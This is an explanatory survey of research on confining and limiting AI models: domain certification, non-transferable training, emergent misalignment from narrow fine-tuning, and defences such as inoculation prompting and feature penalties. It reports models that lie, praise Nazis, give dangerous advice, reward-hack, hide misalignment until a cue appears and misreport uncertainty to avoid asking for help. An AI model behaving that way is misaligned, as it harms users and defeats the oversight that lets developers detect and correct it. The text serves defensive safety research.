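Training reduces L_allowed, the error on permitted images, and increases L_blocked, the error on forbidden ones. α scales the second term, and the limit β stops it from dominating. D measures how far apart the network's internal representations of the two kinds of image are. Without D, the network might learn to fail only in its last layers, which an attacker could repair with a few labelled examples.

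In one experiment, the approved domain was MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the blocked domain was USPS, a collection of digits scanned from envelopes. Both contain the numerals 0 to 9. A network trained normally on MNIST read 98.9% of MNIST digits and 86.4% of USPS digits correctly. After non-transferable training, it read 97.9% of MNIST digits and 14.5% of USPS digits correctly, where guessing would give about 10%.

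A second version of the method needs no examples of the forbidden data. A generator makes distorted variants of the permitted images to stand in for everything else, which is close to denying by default. With this version, the MNIST network scored 98.9% on MNIST and 13.8% on USPS. The restriction was less consistent than in the first version, though, and a network trained on synthetic digits still classified 39.2% of MNIST images correctly.

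Wang and colleagues tried six techniques for removing hidden marks from a network, and none restored the blocked performance. Later attacks did, including one described by Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025) in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* that fine-tuned the network on less than 10% of the permitted data and used no forbidden images. Hong and colleagues then ran 15 attacks against five methods of this kind and judged their robustness unsatisfactory. The method therefore discourages casual reuse of a downloaded model but will not stop someone willing to retrain it.

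Nearly all of this work concerns images, where approved and unapproved data look different. A network can learn to detect the visual style of scanned envelopes, for example, but permitted and forbidden requests to a shop's AI assistant may be written in the same style.

### A bound that holds for every prompt

Tests of scoping cover only the prompts that somebody tried. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) wanted a limit on off-domain answers that holds for any prompt. Their method, VALID, adds a small "guide" model trained from scratch on text from the approved domain. The guide only estimates how likely an answer would be as text from that domain, and it never receives the user's prompt. It is too weak to answer users itself.

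1. The general model L reads the prompt x and proposes an answer y, which is N tokens long.
2. The software compares L(y | x), the probability that the general model gave this answer, with G(y), the probability that the guide gives it.
3. If L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN)·G(y), the software sends the answer. The number k sets how strict the test is.
4. Otherwise it asks for another answer. After T failures it abstains.

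A limit on the whole system M follows directly. On each attempt, the system can send y only if y passes the test, and in that case the chance that L proposed it was at most 2^(kN)·G(y). With T attempts,

M(y | x) ≤ T·2^(kN)·G(y) for every prompt x.

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side, so no jailbreak can raise the limit. Suppose k is 5, T is 1 and an answer has 20 tokens. If the guide gives each token of an off-domain answer a probability of about one in a thousand (2⁻¹⁰), the limit is 2¹⁰⁰ × 2⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. For an answer within the domain, the guide might give each token a probability of one in 16. The limit is then above 1, so it does not restrict the answer.

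In Emde and colleagues' medical experiment, the general model was Llama 3 8B and the guide model had 184 million parameters. Llama alone scored 73.4% on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. Limiting the probability of each off-domain answer in the test set to one in 100,000 lowered the score to 66.7%, because the software rejected some correct answers. A limit of one in ten billion lowered it to 47.7%. Emde and colleagues suggest that a company handling ten requests a second and willing to accept one bad answer a year would want a limit of about one in a billion, which is between those two.

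The bound applies to each exact answer separately, but a plan for tax fraud can be worded in countless ways. If a trillion wordings each had a limit of one in ten billion, the limits would add up to 100, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. The researchers also can't list every forbidden answer, so they certify the system against a sample, in this case answers to general-knowledge questions.

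The guide also scores the answer without the question. In an example from Emde and colleagues, a tax adviser's chatbot could answer "Once a year" when someone asks how often a tax report is due, which is fine, or when someone asks how often to shower. The guide would give both answers the same score. Training the general model to repeat the subject in its answers would help, because "You should shower once a year" does not look like tax advice. But the guide captures little of what sentences mean, so it may rate two contradictory sentences about tax as equally typical. VALID can keep an answer on the subject, but the answer may still be false or harmful.

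### Written limits for vehicles and for language

Makers of automated vehicles have a more settled way to confine a system. An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a vehicle is designed to drive itself, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. A driverless taxi might be allowed to operate only inside a mapped district, below 60 kilometres an hour and outside heavy rain. These conditions are written down before the taxi carries passengers. A satellite receiver, a speedometer and a rain sensor can check them independently of the driving software, and an inspector can check them again with separate instruments. If it starts to rain heavily, the taxi has to pull over or hand control to someone else.

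A scoped language model has no such instruments. Yunis and colleagues defined their domain with examples, and in all their methods the model or a network reading its activations determined whether a query was in the domain. A user can try to disguise a request by changing its wording, whereas a passenger cannot move the taxi into its district by describing the trip differently. VALID is the closest to an outside check because its guide does not use the prompt, but the guide is itself a model that represents the domain imperfectly.

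Some difficulty would remain even with better instruments, because a request can fit the domain in form but not in effect. Suppose the shop's assistant helps customers write gift messages. A customer orders a kettle for a neighbour and asks for a message saying what will happen if the neighbour parks across the drive again. This is a gift message attached to a real order, but it is also a threat. Allowing all gift messages would let it through, while banning them would take away a service that nearly every customer uses innocently. To block only the threats, the system has to work out how a message will affect the person who reads it, which a list of topics can't specify.

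A model that stays within its approved domain can still behave badly there. Delcourt and colleagues mention New York City's MyCity chatbot, whose on-topic answers gave false information about tenants' rights and encouraged illegal behaviour.

Some of a language system's limits can still be written down like a vehicle's. Ordinary software can check which customer has logged in, which orders that customer may see, how large a refund is and whether a message will go to a third party. The shop could let its assistant draft any gift message but hold those addressed to someone else until an employee reads them. That check would work on the kettle order regardless of what the customer had typed.

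## Limiting how far training generalizes, and caution on unfamiliar ground

Holding gift messages for an employee to read limits what the shop's assistant can do, whatever it has learned. A developer can also try to limit the learning, so that what the assistant learns from one task affects only that task. Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 how far the effects of training on one task can spread. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with Python and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw. The users had not asked for the flaw, and the assistant did not mention it.

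After training on a narrow coding task, the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as how to make money quickly. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, rising to 65% when the prompts resembled the coding task. This effect is called emergent misalignment, and narrow examples in the context can also produce it.

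Betley and colleagues ran two controls. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither made the model broadly misaligned in their tests, so the insecure code alone cannot explain the effect. They suggested that without a legitimate reason for the code, training pushes the model towards a malicious character.

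The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct (*Re-Emergent Misalignment*, 2025), but later researchers produced it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. Training on harmless answers that express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, also produced it.

### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

A model trained on insecure code could lower its training error just as well by learning only to write insecure code as by becoming generally misaligned. Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that the narrow solution requires a larger change to the weights and is less stable.

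A toy calculation shows how a smaller change to a model can spread further. Suppose the model's tendency to do harm is a + b·c, where c is 0.5 for coding requests and 0 for all others, and a and b start at 0. Training must raise this tendency to 1 for code. Setting a = 0 and b = 2 affects only code and is a change of length √(a² + b²) = 2. The shortest change that works is a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, with a length of about 0.9. It fits the training data equally well but raises the tendency to 0.8 on every other request.

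Adjusting the pace of training does not seem to help. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports tests of 29 learning schedules on one model and subject. None improved behaviour on unrelated questions while reaching an equally low training error.

### Staying close to the original model

A developer can penalize the model for departing from its original behaviour. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested this for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. The software runs each training example through both the model in training and a frozen copy of the original. It then minimizes

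L = L_task + λ·KL,

where L_task is the ordinary training error and KL measures how far the two models' probabilities differ. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Researchers compared the penalty with several other defences. Persona steering adds an "evil" direction to the model's activations during training, so that training pushes the weights less in that direction, and then removes it afterwards. Inoculation adds a request for bad behaviour to the training prompts. Another method mixes 5% ordinary good answers into the training data, selecting answers to which an aligned model assigns a much higher probability than misaligned models do.

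The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-7B. The first two results columns are averages over four training sets: insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. The bad advice stands in for whatever narrow lesson a customer wants to teach, so a defence that only stopped the spread would leave the second results column unchanged. The last column comes from separate training on algebra in which the symbols for plus, minus, times and divide have swapped meanings.

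| Defence | Harmful answers to general questions | Harmful answers in the trained subject | Altered algebra solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 34.0 |
| Penalty for departing from the original | 1.6 | 19.2 | 0.3 |
| Persona steering | 0.8 | 22.8 | 35.3 |
| Inoculation | 11.5 | 34.6 | 35.6 |
| Selected good examples | 1.0 | 36.3 | 35.7 |

The penalty nearly eliminated the spread, but it also roughly halved how much the model learned of the narrow lesson and kept it from learning the altered algebra at all. It applies to harmful and harmless changes alike. How much useful learning is lost depends on the task. On questions in Faroese, a language the model had probably seen little of, the penalized model scored 44.6% and the ordinary one 41.6%. These figures come from single training runs.

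Persona steering has a different weakness in that it can harm performance on the task being taught. When Kaczér and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach a smaller model school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a defence but fell to 38% with steering at the same strength as in the table. The penalty lowered the final score by only three points, but Soligo and colleagues found that a little further training without it brings the broad misalignment back.

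### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, restricts only the part of the model's activity that carries an unwanted concept.

1. The developer looks for a direction u, a vector of length 1, that represents the concept in the model's activations.
2. During fine-tuning, the software removes that direction from each activation h at the chosen layers:

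   h′ = h − (h·u)u.

3. Training adjusts the weights while the concept is missing, so it cannot reduce the error by making the model rely on it more.
4. After training, the developer stops removing the direction and uses the model normally.

In practice the concept may need several directions. Results for CAFT are mixed so far. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports that it substantially reduced backdoors, meaning bad behaviours that a hidden trigger sets off, in several families of models. But in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), it only modestly reduced the biases that narrow training had left in the activations. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared CAFT with other methods in nine experiments. On average, it was worse than the best of them at suppressing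 unwanted behaviour while keeping wanted behaviour.

A related method has clearer figures for emergent misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on bad financial advice and compared it with the original to find which internal features had changed. They kept 20 features that passed a causal test: pushing the feature one way made the original model misbehave, and pushing it the other way improved the misaligned one. They then fine-tuned the original again with an added penalty. For a feature that grows with misalignment, the penalty is

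max(0, z − z₀)²,

where z is the feature's activity in the model in training and z₀ its activity in the original. The penalty is zero unless the feature becomes stronger than it was, so training can change everything else freely.

Without the penalty, 40% of answers to general questions were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21% with almost no loss of quality. A very strong one reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers became incoherent. Freezing the layers after the penalized one largely avoided this problem. Penalizing the 20 features from finance also worked in other subjects. Across six subjects, one penalty setting cut misalignment by 93%, while the model's success at the narrow task fell by about 4% in relative terms. Penalizing 20 random features did not work.

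These results are for one pass through the training data. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's tests suggest that the model had come to use other directions, in the same layer or earlier, that had the same effect. Adding newly discovered features to the list kept misalignment lower, so a developer who trains for longer may have to repeat the search.

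### Inoculation prompting

The control with a legitimate request points to a cheaper remedy. If a reason for the insecure code limits what the model learns from it, a developer can write such a reason into the training data. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used this procedure:

1. The developer writes a short system prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant."
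2. The developer puts it in front of the training examples and fine-tunes as usual.
3. When the model goes into use, the developer leaves the prompt out.

Tan and colleagues think this works because the prompt already makes the bad answers more likely, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. In one test, they trained GPT-4.1 with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish" on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then answered other questions in English but still often used capitals.

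The "malicious, evil" prompt also greatly reduced emergent misalignment from training on three datasets, including insecure code and unpopular tastes, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. For insecure code, a similarly worded prompt that did not mention the flaw did not help.

Anthropic has used the technique in training Claude. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that it cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in models that had learned reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high score by cheating, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

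Inoculation has worked less well in other studies. In Kaczér and colleagues' comparison, it removed only about two-fifths of the harmful answers from the 7-billion-parameter model, though it did better on a 32-billion-parameter one. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), who developed the technique independently, found that prompts work better if they already bring out the bad behaviour before training, which makes the technique harder to use on a model that refuses. Riché and colleagues could not inoculate a safety-trained model against hate speech because it would not produce hate speech on request.

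Inoculation can also suppress behaviour that the developer wants. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares methods on data that mixes wanted and unwanted behaviour. It measures leakage, which is unwanted behaviour that nobody asked for, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a Qwen model, ordinary inoculation reduced leakage from 0.89 to 0.29, but retention of the wanted behaviour fell from 90% to 19%. In an OLMo model, leakage did not change and retention fell by half.

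### Misalignment that waits for a cue

An inoculated model has been trained to misbehave under one prompt, and other prompts may trigger the misbehaviour too. Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation and two common remedies, diluting bad training data with good data and training on good data afterwards. In each case the model looked safe on ordinary questions but misbehaved when a question contained a cue from its training.

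| Training | Misaligned answers without the cue (%) | With the cue (%) | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on recipes, the 20% with fish being poisonous | 0 | 8.7 on one question | A fishing trip |
| GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat | Under 0.4 | 25.0 | A request to format the answer as code |
| GPT-4o on insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near 0 | 0.4 | The same |
| GPT-4.1 on insecure code for legitimate purposes | Near 0 | 7.1 | A mention of class materials |

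The results in the last row qualify the original finding. The educational framing had hidden some of the misalignment in GPT-4.1, although GPT-4o showed hardly any. The results in the third row are more reassuring, since after later harmless training only about one answer in 250 was bad, even with the cue.

It can be hard to predict which prompts will bring back a behavior that inoculation has suppressed. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. When they later asked for that format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated this in nine of ten training runs. But putting the same sentence back in the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%, and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back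 in many cases. A different inoculation prompt worked better, and only close paraphrases of it restored the persona.

The results depend on whose answers a model trains on and whether those answers include reasoning. After GPT-4.1 was trained to tell obvious lies using another model's answers, the inoculation prompt led it to give misaligned answers to general questions 21.6% of the time. When it was trained on its own answers instead, the rate was 11.6%, and prompts with a similar form no longer had any effect. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers that included reasoning lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Anthropic's models also learn from their own answers and reason before they reply, which may partly explain why inoculation worked well for them.

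After inoculation, some prompts can still bring back the unwanted behaviour, and researchers have begun trying to predict which ones. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which uses an invented word as the inoculation, every cue tested raised misalignment, and even prompts that negated the word often did so. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt is more likely to restore the behaviour if it produces an internal state similar to the one produced by the inoculation prompt. Developers could use this similarity to choose which prompts to test. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a possible remedy. Combining inoculation with training data that included the model's descriptions of itself reduced the spread of the behaviour to similar prompts.

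An evaluator who doesn't know about the fish recipes has no reason to ask about fishing trips, so a low rate of emergent misalignment on standard questions is weak evidence that training removed the misalignment.

### Stopping or asking for help

These methods all require the developer to know which lesson is unwanted. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* addresses cases where the right behaviour can't be determined from the training data. Suppose a robot learned to make coffee on a clear worktop, and one day there is a vase in the way. Its training is consistent with both breaking the vase and avoiding it. The developer could add vases to the training data, but not every object that might stand on a worktop. A human supervisor could catch the error but may react too slowly, and constant supervision becomes impractical with many robots.

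Plaut therefore accepts that systems will encounter unfamiliar situations and wants them to recognize these situations, ask for help, and do something safe until help arrives. Unlike scoping, this approach also applies to approved tasks.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) proved that an agent can learn in this way without first making disastrous mistakes. Let μₜ be the chance that the agent's action at step t avoids catastrophe. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe over T steps is the product

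μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T.

Even small risks add up. If the agent's chance of surviving each step, μₜ, is always 0.999, it has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and less than a 0.01% chance of surviving 10,000. Ordinary trial and error doesn't work here because it requires being able to recover from errors.

The theorem has three main assumptions. The first is that a mentor answers whenever the agent asks. The second is that when a new input resembles one the mentor has already dealt with, the mentor's earlier action is nearly as safe in the new case. The third is that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that a standard algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. Under these conditions, there is an algorithm whose chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's as T grows, while the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero. Without the third assumption, any algorithm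 must in general either keep asking at a steady rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

The agent is only guaranteed to be about as safe as its mentor. The assumption about resemblance is also hard to meet, because a small difference can reverse the right action. For example, refund requests dated one day before and one day after the deadline look almost the same but can call for opposite decisions.

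A prompt instruction can make language-model agents more cautious without any of these methods. Bonagiri, Plaut and colleagues (2025) found that such agents tend to act even when there is danger. They added an instruction telling the agent that it could quit, and should if it could not rule out harmful consequences. Safety scores rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. For the shop's assistant, quitting could mean passing an unusual complaint to an employee, which works only if employees have time to handle these complaints.

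### Recognizing an unfamiliar input

An agent must notice that it needs help before it can ask for it. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to flag inputs unlike the training data, and researchers have studied it extensively for image classifiers. Plaut and colleagues tested it on CoinRun, a video game in which an agent jumps over walls and gaps to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided enemies and gaps but ran past the coin to the right-hand wall, competently pursuing the wrong goal.

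The researchers then let the agent hand control to a mentor for the rest of a level. They compared methods for deciding when to ask for help by the score the agent achieved with a given amount of it. The baseline was to ask at the start of randomly chosen levels, and two elaborate kinds of detector did no better. The agent did do better with one simple rule, which was to ask when the probability of its most likely action fell below a set threshold.

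The best rule was to ask for help at random moments during play. An agent that finishes quickly will probably never ask, while one stuck at the wall eventually will. This works only because running to the wall does no harm. If the wrong goal had been dangerous, help might have come too late. Plaut suspects that the detectors failed because a small yellow coin in a new place is a much subtler change than the ones they were designed to find.

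A low probability on a language model's answer may be a warning sign that the answer is wrong. Plaut, Khanh and Trinh (2025) found that before a model becomes a chat assistant, these probabilities are well calibrated, so answers with a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Later training disrupts this calibration, but answers with higher probabilities still tend to be correct more often, at least on multiple-choice questions. A developer could therefore have the model ask for help when the probability falls below a threshold, but would have to choose that threshold by testing because the probability does not give the true error rate.

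Neither kind of signal is likely to stop emergent misalignment. A question about what to do on a fishing trip is ordinary, and a misaligned model may answer it with high confidence. Plaut also accepts that a misaligned agent would misreport its uncertainty to avoid asking for help. The proposal is meant to make caution part of training, not to catch such an agent after release.

### Safety training has to generalize too

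The main objection to limiting generalization is that safety training depends on it. A developer can train a model to refuse thousands of harmful requests, but the model also needs to refuse harmful requests that weren't in its training data, including ones that attackers disguise. A method that limited generalization from all training would make the model less likely to refuse them.

Experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic show the danger of good behaviour generalizing too little. They took models that had learned reward hacking and gave them safety training on chat-like prompts. Misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent. Narrower learning would probably have made this worse.

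How serious the objection is depends on when the developer applies the limit. Kaczér and colleagues' penalty keeps a model close to a version that has already had safety training, so it helps protect that training from a customer's bad data. Applied during safety training, the same penalty would keep the model close to its earlier, less safe behaviour. Their failed attempts to teach a model algebra suggest that the penalty could block good training that requires a large change, although they did not test it on safety training.

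Their most successful remedy also relied on generalization. The selected good answers added only 5% to the training data and covered general subjects, but cut harmful answers to general questions by about 95%. Dubiński and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because mixing in good data can leave misalignment that appears only when a cue is present.

Riché and colleagues argue that developers rarely want to limit all generalization. They therefore tested methods on data with one wanted and one unwanted trait, both of which would normally spread. A penalty for departing from the original model did worst overall. Their own method trains a small add-on module to show the unwanted trait, attaches it while a second module learns the task, and then discards it. Training puts less pressure on the second module to learn the trait because the first already supplies it. In one test, the training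 answers were all in French written in a cipher. The model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, although that training contained no ordinary French words. However, methods that suppressed more of the unwanted trait often kept less of the wanted one, and the results varied too much between experiments to show how large the improvement was.

In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) made inoculation more selective by adding clean examples. Suppose the shop wants its assistant to learn from an employee who explains products well but flatters customers in nearly every reply. Discarding the flattering replies would leave too few to learn from. The shop could pick out the 5% of replies that explain without flattering, repeat them until they make up a quarter of the training data, and pair them with varied prompts that do not ask for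 flattery. All the other replies would get a prompt that asks for flattery.

In six experiments with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, this approach reduced the unwanted trait more than ordinary inoculation did and, on average, kept more of the wanted one. It also lowered emergent misalignment in all three experiments with harmful advice. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* reports a similar gain for a Qwen model, with leakage of 0.14 compared with 0.29 for ordinary inoculation, and retention of 96% compared with 19%. The models could still show the unwanted trait when explicitly prompted to.

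Treating a bad example as clean increased leakage substantially, while the opposite mistake made little difference. The shop should therefore count a reply as free of flattery only when it is sure, even if very few qualify. In Dymkiewicz and colleagues' experiments, repeating the clean examples reduced leakage even when they made up only 1% of the data.
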